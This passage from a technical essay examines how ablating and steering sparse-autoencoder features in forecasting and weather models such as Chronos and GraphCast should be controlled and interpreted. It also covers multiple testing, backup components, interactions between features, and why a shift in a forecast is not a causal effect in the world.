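Now ablate a feature that adds 0.1 to $f_1$ in the reconstruction. The state becomes $(1.7, 0.9)$ and the forecast 3.68. That is 0.62 below the original forecast but only 0.19 below the forecast from the unedited reconstruction, and 0.19 is the feature's own effect ($0.1 \times 1.9$). In general, let $h$ be the hidden state, $\hat h$ its reconstruction, $\hat h^{(-i)}$ the reconstruction without feature $i$, and $F$ the rest of the forecaster. Then

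$$F(\hat h^{(-i)}) - F(h) = \underbrace{F(\hat h) - F(h)}_{\text{rewriting}} + \underbrace{F(\hat h^{(-i)}) - F(\hat h)}_{\text{feature } i}$$

For a given input, the rewriting term is the same whichever feature one ablates.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the unedited reconstruction as the baseline when measuring how single features affect a language model. Another experiment in the paper zeros the features and then adds the SAE's error, $h - \hat h$, back to the state, so the original run can serve as the baseline. In the example, the error is $(0.2, 0.1)$, the edited state is $(1.9, 1)$, and the forecast is 4.11, again a shift of −0.19. The two methods agree here because the model is linear. They can differ in a nonlinear network, because the first measures the feature's effect near the reconstruction and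 the second measures it near the model's original state.

### The Chronos ablations

Mishra compared ablated forecasts from Chronos with forecasts from the original state. The main experiment used 256 stretches of the electricity-transformer records, with 64-step forecasts and four sampled futures. Mishra ablated 64 features, one at a time, at each of three encoder layers (early, middle and final) and gave the network the SAE's edited reconstruction of the state. A larger run at the final layer covered 200 features, with 1,024 stretches and eight samples. All 392 ablations across the two runs made the forecasts worse.

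| Encoder layer | Features | Mean rise in CRPS | Median | Largest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
| Middle | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
| Final | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
| Final, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

Mishra concludes that every tested feature carries information that the model uses and cannot get from the remaining features. The middle layer had the largest effects, and 1,024 of its features were labelled as responding to upward jumps, while only 45 were labelled as seasonal. Mishra therefore infers that Chronos depends more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising cycles.

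Mishra also removed features cumulatively. After 64 removals, CRPS had risen from 2.61 to 25.32 at the middle layer and from 7.05 to 21.54 at the early layer. At the final layer it fell from 3.62 to 2.73, so the forecasts improved. Mishra suggests that some final-layer features help with other kinds of data in Chronos's broad training set but worsen forecasts on these records.

The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation for much of this. The effects of ablating the two hundred features average 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and features with different roles are unlikely to have such similar effects. One would expect this pattern if rewriting the state raised CRPS by about 2.4 in every run and the ablations themselves added almost nothing. This is an inference from the published figures, because Mishra does not report the CRPS of the reconstruction with all its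 features in place.

The cumulative results fit this explanation. In the larger run, CRPS was 3.59 at the start of the curve and 3.58 after 200 features had been removed. If removing each feature added 2.37 to CRPS, removing 200 should have made the forecasts much worse. The listed checkpoints begin with one feature already removed, so the 3.59 probably includes the rewriting error, which would put the original CRPS near 1.2.

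A large rewriting error could also explain why every effect at the final layer was positive. If rewriting alone worsens the forecast by 2.4 and removing a feature improves it by 0.1, the forecast still ends up worse by 2.3. Even a feature that is never active would show a positive effect, because zeroing it changes nothing and leaves only the rewriting error. Mishra reports that 54.0 percent of features were active at the final layer, 23.3 percent at the middle layer and 4.8 percent at the early one.

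Rewriting alone cannot account for the 38.61 increase in CRPS at the middle layer, because half the ablations there raised CRPS by 1.26 or less. But the 38.61 comes from the small run, and small runs can be noisy. At the final layer, the largest effect was 11.65 in the small run and 2.44 in the larger one, which tested three times as many features. The improvement from removing final-layer features also shrank, from 0.89 to 0.01. At the middle layer, removing 64 features together left CRPS at 25.32, lower than it must have been after the worst single removal. Interactions between features or noise could explain this. Mishra describes the small configuration's results as directional but statistically limited.

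Running the unedited reconstruction once at each layer would show how much of these effects belongs to the features.

### A forecasting test with the rewritten baseline

Liu and Xie include that baseline in TSEVAL, the evaluation protocol they published with their time-series SAE. For a feature $i$, the protocol computes

$$\mathrm{FIS}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(\hat h^{(-i)}), y) - \ell(F(\hat h), y)\big]$$

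where $\ell$ is the forecast error and $y$ the actual outcome. Both terms use the reconstruction, so the rewriting error is common to both.

The protocol also has a direct-edit control, which subtracts the feature's contribution $z_i d_i$ (its value times its stored direction) from the original hidden state. Since the decoder is a sum, $\hat h^{(-i)} = \hat h - z_i d_i$, and therefore

$$h - z_i d_i = \hat h^{(-i)} + (h - \hat h)$$

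This is the same edit as zeroing the feature and adding the error back. If FIS and the direct edit give similar results, those results do not depend on the SAE's error.

Liu and Xie also try to reduce that error's effect on the forecast. After ordinary training, they fine-tune the SAE with a penalty on the difference between $F(\hat h)$ and $F(h)$. On one transformer dataset, their normalised measure of how much rewriting changes the forecast was 0.0051 for their SAE and 0.0108 for a TopK SAE, the kind Mishra used.

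They stress that FIS is "not a causal effect estimator". Because it measures a change in score, it can also be near zero for a feature that causes a large forecast shift. In a case study, Liu and Xie measured the forecast shift itself. They used PatchTST, a forecaster that cuts each series into short patches, and paired each feature that tracked a physical property of the signal with a control feature that tracked it less closely. The two features in each pair were active at rates within a factor of 1.4 of each other.

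On the three datasets, removing the selected features shared by all variables moved the forecast 2.04, 2.05 and 2.40 times as far as removing their controls. For features reserved for one variable, the ratios were 2.97, 1.06 and 1.30, so on the second dataset removing the selected features had hardly more effect than removing their controls. Liu and Xie tested each feature on only the 12 inputs that activated it most. They matched the controls to the selected features by how often they were active but not by how strongly, so part of a ratio of two could come from the selected features having larger values.

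### What a control should match

The simplest control is a push of the same length in a random direction. For a small push, the forecast shifts by roughly the length of the push times the forecast's slope in that direction. If $g$ is the vector of slopes, a random unit push in $d$ dimensions typically shifts the forecast by $\lVert g \rVert / \sqrt d$. In the running example $g = (1.9, 0.5)$, so the typical random shift is 1.39. A unit push on the first factor shifts the forecast by 1.9, which is only moderately above that baseline, while the same push on the second factor shifts it by 0.5, which is well below.

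In a state with 1,024 numbers, a perturbation in a random direction typically shifts the forecast $1/32$ as much as an equally large one in the steepest direction. Perturbing almost any direction in which real states vary will probably shift the forecast more than that, so we learn little about one particular factor when its shift exceeds the random baseline.

The choice of random perturbation can change the conclusion. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes early work that found SAE errors damaged a language model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Two follow-up studies found that the gap disappeared with a different random baseline.

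In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) built a stricter control for image classifiers. They ablated a block of the network by replacing the block's output with its average. In a second run, they shuffled the entries of the change this made to the state and applied the shuffled change at the same place. The shuffled change has the same length as the original but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They call the difference in accuracy between the two runs the content effect.

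In the smallest MambaVision model, the average content effect, meaning the difference in damage between real and shuffled ablations, lay between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. Ablating its blocks did little damage, 0.34 points on average, and most of that depended on where in the network the change was made. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so the test can detect content when it matters. The same test can be applied directly to a forecaster by shuffling the entries of the state change and comparing the resulting forecast shifts with the real one.

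For SAE features, a natural control is another feature that is active about as often and as strongly as the one being tested. Hoang and colleagues used 20 random sets of such matched features for each set they tested. In one task, zeroing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while zeroing the matched sets left it at 93.6 percent on average.

Controls can also isolate what a donor series contributes. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes copying state changes from donor series into new inputs of two forecasters, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos 2. One control is a random change of the same size. Another shuffles the donor's earlier history but keeps its last 96 values, to test whether those values are enough. A third uses donors generated by the opposite rule. If the edit transfers the rule, these donors should not push the forecast the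 same way.

*SteerCast* (2026) steers a forecaster along a direction retrieved from similar training cases. Steering along the average of all the training directions also improved the forecasts on both test datasets. Matching the direction to the input lowered the mean squared error by a further 0.044 on US birth records but only 0.004 on transformer data, so most of the benefit on the transformer data was not specific to the input.

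None of these controls tests whether the SAE found the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some components fixed at random values or kept close to them. On a benchmark that edits one fact in a language model without disturbing others, these SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. A successful edit therefore shows that the SAE's directions can be used to change the state, but a largely random set of directions can work too.

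### Held-out cases and many tests

Testing hundreds of features and reporting the largest effect usually overstates that effect, because the selected feature tends to be one whose measurement error happened to be large and positive. Choosing features, layers and push sizes on one set of series and measuring the shift on another avoids this bias. The second set should come from different series or a later period, since overlapping windows of one series share most of their values.

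*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* follows this order, fixing its main settings on development data before a separate confirmation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* applies the same idea to the size of the edit. It fits a line to each component's response at three strengths, then uses that fixed line to predict the response at two untried strengths, with a median error of 9 percent of the component's range.

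Testing many features also produces false positives. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the feature had no special effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, testing all 8,192 features of a Chronos SAE would flag about 410 even if none had a special effect, and testing 392 would flag about 20. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00013 for 392, keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5 percent. Kousar and Zia use Holm's refinement, which compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, where $m$ is the number of tests, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

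Reaching these thresholds would take many matched controls. With 20 controls, the smallest possible rank-based p-value is $1/21$, or 0.048, which a feature gets only if it beats all of them. Reaching 0.00013 would take 7,839 controls for each feature.

A less strict aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported features. The standard procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$ and $q$ is the tolerated share. With $q = 0.05$, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* retains 68 of 81 tested directions.

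*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses another method, called knockoffs, to select 129 features with a target of 10 percent false selections. About 13 of them may be false, though the guarantee applies to the average over repeated studies and not to this particular list. The method tests features against labelled data, so it shows an association with the labels and does not replace the perturbation.

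### When the forecast does not move

A shift near zero may only mean that the measurement was imprecise. Kousar and Zia treat a content effect as equivalent to zero only if its 90 percent interval lies within 0.10 percentage points of zero, a margin they fixed before the main runs. For a forecast, the margin could be the smallest shift that would change a decision.

Even a precisely measured shift of zero does not show that a factor is unused. Suppose a network computes its forecast as $\max(a, b)$, and both $a$ and $b$ are 3. Ablating either one leaves the forecast at 3, while ablating both lowers it to 0. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that a feature the model uses may still be dispensable under ablation.

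*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. In a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, three components called attention heads help the model answer "Mary". The model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together.

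To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each component twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads $S$ already removed:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal E(u)$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the size of the change in output when component $u$ is ablated. The paper proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its score ranked the known backups at 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best intact-model method. The control used sets of three heads that matched the main heads in damage, change in output and depth, found by searching 5,000 random sets. Removing these matched sets instead of the main heads gave an average ranking of 0.40 on held-out prompts.

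*Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead attributes the compensation to opposition already at work in the intact model. It varies the strength $\lambda$ of an upstream signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed) and finds that a later component's contribution follows

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 68 directions with a reliable slope, 52 had a negative $\gamma_r$, which indicates such opposition. In the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads tested followed the line, and all seven had negative slopes.

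Partial edits can help distinguish the two accounts. A backup component that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should change in proportion to it. Results at intermediate edit strengths favour the second account for the components tested, although the selection of directions was biased towards those that produce recognisable words.

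For networks that predict numbers, the evidence so far concerns whole layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data. When a middle or late layer is skipped, performance drops but the following layers restore it, whereas they usually cannot make up for a missing early layer. *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) finds that only a few layers in eight trained time-series models change the internal state substantially. Wiliński and colleagues removed the inner layers from groups of similar layers in MOMENT. After fine-tuning, the reduced model had a squared error of 0.388 on one electricity-transformer dataset, compared with 0.385 for the full model, and used less than half the memory. Perturbing a single factor in a redundant layer may well have almost no effect, but none of these experiments measured single factors.

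Averaging over inputs can also hide an effect. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in many contexts and found that few changed the output in the same direction every time. The spread of shifts across inputs is therefore worth reporting along with the mean.

### Why single effects need not add up

For two factors, the interaction is the part of the joint shift that the separate shifts leave unexplained:

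$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

The interaction between two factors is zero in a linear model, but it can be large in the earlier model with a hidden term, $2f_1 + f_2 + 10\max(0, f_1 - f_2 - 1.5)$. From $(0, 0)$, raising $f_1$ by 1 shifts the forecast by 2, and lowering $f_2$ by 1 shifts it by −1. Doing both shifts it by 6, because the difference between the factors now exceeds 1.5. The separate shifts add up to only 1, so the interaction is 5, which is larger than either separate effect.

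Interactions can be this large in real networks. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from MambaVision, the drop in accuracy was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from what the blocks computed together. For neighbouring pairs of blocks, however, shuffled changes reproduced most of the compounding when the shuffling preserved the alignment between the two changes.

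In Mishra's Chronos results, by contrast, the 64 single effects at the middle layer add up to about 330, far more than the CRPS of 25.32 reached after cumulative removal. If each single effect includes the same rewriting error, the sum includes that error 64 times, so one cannot tell how much of the gap is due to interaction.

Measuring every interaction is impractical for more than a few factors, since 64 features have 2,016 pairs and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible combinations. Gong and colleagues show that when a group of components is removed, the change in another component's effect equals the sum of all interactions between that component and the group. A handful of runs can therefore give the total, but not the individual interactions. The total is not enough to calculate percentages such as "factor A explains 40 percent of the forecast", which also need a rule for dividing the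 interactions among the factors.

### Editing the whole state

Experiments that change the entire state at once can show that a model's forecasts are steerable, but not that any one factor caused the result.

Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, tested whether forecasters have an internal concept of a market crash. They used Chronos and Toto, a forecaster with 103 million weights, on 128-day stretches of the NASDAQ-100 stock index. At one layer, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each hidden dimension over the stretch. They then gave the state $A$ of a target period the statistics of a donor period:

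$$\tilde A_{\text{target}} = \frac{A_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_{\text{target}} + \epsilon}\,\sigma_{\text{donor}} + \mu_{\text{donor}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Donor statistics from the crashes of 2000, 2008 or 2020 made forecasts for calm periods turn down, and calm statistics suppressed forecast downturns. The 2000 crash produced steeper declines than that of 2008, and the 2020 crash milder ones. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models represent crashes as a concept with degrees of severity.

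The experiment shows that the edit controls the forecast, but the edit cannot fully support the conclusion about a crash concept. In the large version of Chronos, the edit replaces 2,048 statistics, two for each of 1,024 dimensions. A crash differs from a calm period in level, slope and volatility, and any of these could drive the forecast. Donors that decline just as steeply but smoothly, or fluctuate just as much without declining, would help to separate these factors. The paper's artificial crashes do not separate them, because a single severity setting steepens the decline, raises the volatility and makes sudden drops larger and more frequent.

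Wiliński and colleagues' earlier steering of MOMENT and Chronos had a cleaner contrast, between artificial series that differed in a chosen property such as trend or periodicity. They could also combine trend and periodicity, so that the model's output for a flat series both rose and oscillated. But they edited every layer and position, which in the encoder of the large Chronos would mean 24 layers of 1,024 numbers at each position. The result therefore shows that the whole edit is enough to produce a trend, but not which part of it the model uses for trends.

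One can narrow such an edit by transplanting a single factor in one run and everything except that factor in another. If the model has interactions, the two runs may still give different values for the factor's share. In the model with the hidden term, moving the whole state from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$ shifts the forecast by 6. The first factor contributes 2 if it moves before the second and 7 if it moves after it.

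## A test worked through: storm features in a weather model

In December 2025, MacMillan and Ouellette presented an SAE feature in GraphCast that follows tropical cyclones and showed that scaling it changes a forecast hurricane. Eleven months later, in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) perturbed GraphCast features for two processes that strengthen such storms and compared the effects with those of control edits.

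Results like these can be evidence for or against four claims: that the model uses the feature, that the feature's label fits, that the edit improves forecasts, and that something is true of real storms. The evidence from the GraphCast experiments differs for each claim.

### A feature that follows cyclones

GraphCast has no variable for cyclones. At each point of its global grid, it models five surface variables, including sea-level pressure and rainfall, and six atmospheric variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). That makes 227 numbers per point, and any internal signal for cyclones has to come from combining them.

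MacMillan and Ouellette used the F1 score to measure how well a feature's activity marks cyclones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of flagged points that belong to a cyclone, and recall $R$ is the share of cyclone points that the feature flags. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

With an F1 score of 0.48, if precision and recall are equal, about half the points the feature flags are false alarms, and it misses about half the cyclone points. But cyclones are hard to flag because they are rare. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5 percent of grid points in global climate simulations. At that rate, flagging every point would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.005 and an F1 score of 0.01. The best neuron therefore did about as well as flagging every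 point, assuming cyclones are about as rare in the GraphCast data. The scores support the label "cyclone" for feature 3243, but they don't show that GraphCast uses the feature.

### Scaling the cyclone feature

To test that, MacMillan and Ouellette scaled the feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida and kept the SAE's rewriting error in the state. Multiplying feature $i$ by $\alpha$ and adding the error back comes to

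$$\tilde h = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at one mesh point and $z_i d_i$ is the feature's value there times its stored direction. Where the feature is silent, $z_i$ is zero and the edit does nothing, which confines the initial change to places where the feature is active.

The forecast hurricane's intensity responded as the label predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette also checked that the altered storms still obeyed physical balances, which tie a storm's variables to one another. In gradient wind balance, for example, the pressure difference that pushes air towards the centre matches the forces that act outwards on the circling wind:

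$$\frac{v^2}{r} + fv = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial r}$$

Here $v$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ the distance from it, $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation, $\rho$ the density of air and $p$ the pressure. At 20 degrees latitude and 100 kilometres from the centre, doubling the wind from 20 to 40 metres per second requires a pressure slope 3.6 times as steep. An edit that strengthened the wind without changing the pressure would break this balance.

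Scaling one feature changed the storm in a coordinated way. This is good evidence that the later layers respond to the feature as part of a cyclone, and it adds some support to the feature's label.

The balances are weaker evidence about the feature than they may seem, because a weather network can produce balanced storms for other reasons. Chalumeau and colleagues studied FGN, a newer model whose training scores each variable at each location separately and never directly rewards a realistic link between wind and pressure. Wind and pressure still had a rank correlation of −0.83 across its forecast cyclones, against −0.88 in the reference data, although the storms were too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues decline to infer that the model has learned an explicit physical mechanism. In GraphCast, the layers after the edit may turn many different altered states into balanced storms, so a mislabelled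 feature could also pass this check.

The only evidence for the sea-ice features mentioned earlier is a correlation, and the effect of scaling them would be harder to interpret. GraphCast's 227 outputs don't include sea ice, so a researcher would have to predict in advance how scaling the features should change another output, such as polar air temperature.

Evidence from perturbing one feature is easily mistaken for evidence about another. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) trained an SAE on SONNY, a weather network with 20.5 million weights. One feature peaked over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019, and another peaked over the western Pacific when Typhoon Mangkhut was at its strongest in September 2018. Cheon added increasing amounts of the heatwave feature's direction to the state, which warmed the 24-hour forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 °C on average. In the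 abstract, Cheon describes the typhoon feature as "confirmed by causal steering experiments", but the paper reports steering results only for the heatwave feature.

Those results also lack a control direction. A smooth network responds in proportion to any small enough perturbation, whatever the direction represents, so the almost perfectly proportional warming ($r^2 > 0.99$) does not establish Cheon's interpretation that the feature encodes heatwave intensity on a continuous scale. The five test days also include the day when the feature was most active, so the experiment does not show what the same perturbation would do in an ordinary week.

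### Taking away convection and spin

Gu and Last chose features for two ingredients of a strengthening cyclone, deep convection and low-level vorticity. In deep convection, warm, moist air rises in tall columns and releases heat as its vapour condenses. Low-level vorticity is the spin of the air near the surface. Gu and Last measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, in hectopascals (hPa). Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa, and a cyclone deepens, or strengthens, as its central pressure falls.

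In each of seven storms, Gu and Last moved one feature back towards $q_i$, its value in quiet, storm-free conditions. A full return changes the state to $h + (q_i - z_i)\,d_i$. Returning the convection feature to its quiet value reduced the forecast deepening of the storms by a median of 2.5 hPa. For the vorticity feature, the median reduction was 3.0 hPa. The same change to control features that are active about equally often had a median effect below 0.1 hPa.

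This is the clearest evidence in either study that GraphCast uses particular features. The effects are at least 25 and 30 times as large as those of the matched controls. The edit is also gentler than a plain ablation, because it sets the feature to a value that occurs on real inputs. The combination of feature values may still be unusual, since mature cyclones with weak convection are rare in the training data.

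The controls could be stricter. Matching features by how often they are active does not guarantee that the control is active inside the storm. If it is inactive there, its value is already at the quiet level, so the edit changes nothing and an effect below 0.1 hPa is expected. A better control would be a feature that is equally active in the same storm but has an unrelated label. Gu and Last also used changes in random directions as controls, but in a state this large, a feature can easily have a larger effect than a random change, so the comparison with matched features is stronger evidence.

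Seven storms is also a small sample, and the median does not show how far the other six values lie from it. If each storm were a fair coin flip, a feature would beat its controls in all seven once in 128 tries. Beating them in every storm would therefore be fairly convincing for two features chosen beforehand for physical reasons, but much less so for the best two of 4,096.

### How well the labels fit

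Forecast storms weaken when either feature returns to quiet levels, as expected from the labels "convection" and "vorticity". A second experiment gave a consistent result. When Gu and Last doubled groups of three convection features or three vorticity features at every forecast step, the activity of MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature rose. They mapped this activity next to the feature's activity in two unedited runs. One was an ordinary forecast, in which GraphCast takes its own predictions as input for the next step. In the other, they gave GraphCast the recorded weather at every step, which makes it a useful reference for how active the cyclone feature becomes when the input contains the storm at its recorded strength.

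Neither experiment can distinguish the two labels from each other, or from a vaguer one such as "strong storm". Convection and spin occur together in cyclones, and strengthening either should lower the central pressure. A better test would use weather in which only one of them is present, such as a cluster of thunderstorms that does not rotate. GraphCast predicts rainfall, vertical wind speed and horizontal wind, so one could check whether the convection edit first changes the rain and rising air while the vorticity edit first changes the circulation.

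*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, which appeared a month before Gu and Last's study, gives another reason to treat both names as approximate. It reports that GraphCast's information about a cyclone's attributes is spread over many SAE features, and that single features partly combine several attributes. The paper compared features with storm records from 2018 and 2019, in detail at layer 8 and then across all 16 layers. It presents the matches as correspondence and leaves it to interventions to test whether GraphCast uses these features.

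The two studies complement each other on that question, since Gu and Last supply the kind of interventions the earlier one called for. They are harder to reconcile on the feature labels. If convection is spread over many features, suppressing one removes only part of the model's convection signal, and if that feature also carries other attributes, the edit changes those too. In either case, the 2.5 hPa is the effect of one feature in these storms, not a measure of how much convection contributes to deepening in GraphCast.

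### Better forecasts in hindsight

GraphCast systematically under-forecasts rapid strengthening, so Gu and Last asked whether amplifying the features would help. They scaled features 2401 and 3316 one at a time by various factors and picked the best factor for each storm. With those factors, amplifying convection cut the error in the pressure forecast by a median of 51 percent, and amplifying vorticity cut it by 42 percent.

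Nobody could have obtained these improvements at the time of the forecast, because picking the best factor requires knowing how the storm turned out. If $\alpha = 1$ (no edit) is among the options, the best setting cannot do worse than the unedited forecast. GraphCast's storms also tend to be too weak, so almost any edit that deepens them will help at some strength.

The weakness has a known source. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise squared error, which rewards cautious forecasts. Suppose a low 40 hPa deep will pass over one of two towns, each with probability one half. If the forecast is a low of depth $x$ at both towns, the expected squared error at each is

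$$\tfrac12 (40 - x)^2 + \tfrac12 x^2$$

and this is smallest at $x = 20$. The best forecast by that measure is two lows of half the true depth. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) gives a real case. Five days ahead, GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 kilometres of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. In that work's wider comparison with observed cyclones, GraphCast's storms became weaker relative to the observations as the forecast went further ahead. A version trained with a modified error measure located storms equally well and avoided this growing weakness.

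A fairer test chooses the scaling factor on some storms and measures the error on another. Gu and Last did this too, and the results look quite different:

| Forecast | Pressure error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| No edit | 6.40 |
| Convection amplified, factor chosen on other storms | 7.43 |
| Vorticity amplified, factor chosen on other storms | 2.5 |
| Bias correction | 2.3 |

Amplifying convection now makes the forecasts worse. Amplifying vorticity still improves them a great deal, but slightly less than a plain bias correction, which adjusts the forecast for the model's usual error without changing its internal state.

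Two invented storms show how an edit can correct the forecast it was tuned on and fail on a new one. GraphCast forecasts both storms 6 hPa too weak. Each unit added to $\alpha$ deepens storm A by 3 hPa and storm B by 12 hPa, so a factor of 3 removes the error for A and a factor of 1.5 removes it for B. Using A's factor on B deepens that storm by 24 hPa and leaves an error of 18 hPa, while using B's factor on A leaves an error of 4.5 hPa. The average error with the factors swapped is 11.25 hPa, nearly double the 6 hPa without any edit, because the storms differ in how strongly they respond to the edit. Subtracting 6 hPa from both pressure forecasts would have removed both errors, since the storms share the same bias.

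Repeating an edit at every forecast step can widen such differences. The first factor in the running example decays by a fifth at each step. Multiplying it by 1.5 at each step makes it grow by a fifth instead, since $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, and after four steps it is about five times as large as it would have been without the edit. Any multiplier above 1.25 turns decay into growth. A five-day GraphCast forecast has 20 steps, so a multiplier slightly too large for a particular storm could overshoot badly. This may partly explain the convection result, though the published errors alone cannot confirm it.

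On held-out storms, the convection edit does not improve forecasts. The vorticity edit does, but it reduces pressure error no more than a much simpler correction. The vorticity edit could still be useful if it also improved forecasts of the storm's wind and rain, which a correction to a single number cannot do. Testing this would require scoring those fields separately and comparing the edit with methods that learn from the whole forecast. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, trained correction models on the output of two other weather networks and obtained reliable intensity forecasts up to five days ahead.

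None of this weakens the earlier finding that GraphCast uses the convection feature, because an edit can overshoot only if the forecast responds to it.

### Recorded weather and real storms

Gu and Last compare the edited forecasts with ERA5, the record GraphCast was trained on. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and it shows cyclones as weaker than they were. Gomez and colleagues explain that ERA5 values are averages over grid cells, whereas storm records give values at a point, and that reanalyses understate intensity by more than their coarse grids would explain. ERA5 represents central pressure somewhat better than wind, so pressure is the better measure here.

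An edit that halves the error against ERA5 therefore brings the forecast closer to a weakened version of the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues make the same point about model rankings, where agreement with ERA5 does not establish realistic intensity. An edit that makes the storm stronger than it is in ERA5 might even bring the forecast closer to the actual storm.

Checking against observed storms would help, but Gomez and colleagues note that IBTrACS, the standard archive of cyclone records, gives pressure in steps of 5 hPa. The vorticity edit and the bias correction differ by 0.2 hPa, so telling them apart on such records would take many more than seven storms.

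Even a perfect match with observations would show only that the forecast was accurate. The experiments changed numbers inside GraphCast and did not suppress convection in any real storm, so they can't be used to estimate how much suppressing it would weaken a real cyclone.

### A large effect without a weather label

Gu and Last also found features that follow the computing mesh instead of the weather. Lam and colleagues built this mesh from a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, splitting every triangle into four, six times. They kept the connections from every stage, so the 12 original points have links that span thousands of kilometres, while most points from the last stage connect only to close neighbours.

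A mesh-locked feature is active in a pattern set by the layout of the model's mesh. Weather systems move from day to day, so a pattern that stays in place suggests the feature is not responding to them. Coastlines and mountains also stay in place, so the pattern has to match the mesh rather than the geography.

Ablating one mesh-locked feature raised GraphCast's global forecast error by 19 percent. By that measure the feature is important, but it has no physical meaning. Later layers may need it to identify the points that carry the long connections, which pass information between distant regions. A researcher who ranked features by the damage from ablation, then looked for a weather pattern to explain each top feature, could easily have given this one a meteorological name.

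The 19 percent also depends on replacing the feature with zero. If a feature has nearly the same value at a given point every day, later layers have never received a state without it, and setting it to zero creates one. Replacing the value with its average at that point would change almost nothing. The two results would be compatible because the network relies on the feature being present, but its small day-to-day variations contribute little to the forecast.

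## Why a forecast shift is not the effect of a change in the world

Suppose a model that forecasts household spending has a latent factor that follows consumer confidence, and raising the factor raises the forecast. A government that wants more spending might conclude that it should make consumers more confident. The argument goes:

1. The factor stands for confidence, $X$.
2. Raising the factor raises the forecast of spending, $Y$.
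3. So raising $X$ would raise $Y$.

The checks described so far concern only the two premises, and the conclusion does not follow even if both are true. The second premise is about how the model's forecast changes when the factor is changed, whereas the conclusion is about the effect of an exogenous change in confidence, meaning one whose cause is unrelated to everything else that affects spending. The argument also needs the premise that spending responds to such a change in the same way that the forecast responds to the factor. This can be false even if the model's forecasts are as good as its data allow.

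### A common cause

Let $u$ be income, $c$ confidence this month and $y$ spending next month, all measured as differences from their averages:

$$c = u + e, \qquad y = 2u$$

Income drives both confidence and spending, so it is a confounder. Confidence has no effect on spending. The term $e$ covers everything else that affects confidence, such as the news. Let $u$ and $e$ be independent and Gaussian, with variances 1 and 0.25.

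For a forecaster that receives only confidence, the best forecast is a multiple of $c$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(e)} = \frac{2}{1.25} = 1.6$$

If the latent factor equals $c$, raising it by one shifts the forecast by 1.6. But an advertising campaign that made people one unit more confident without changing their incomes would not change spending.

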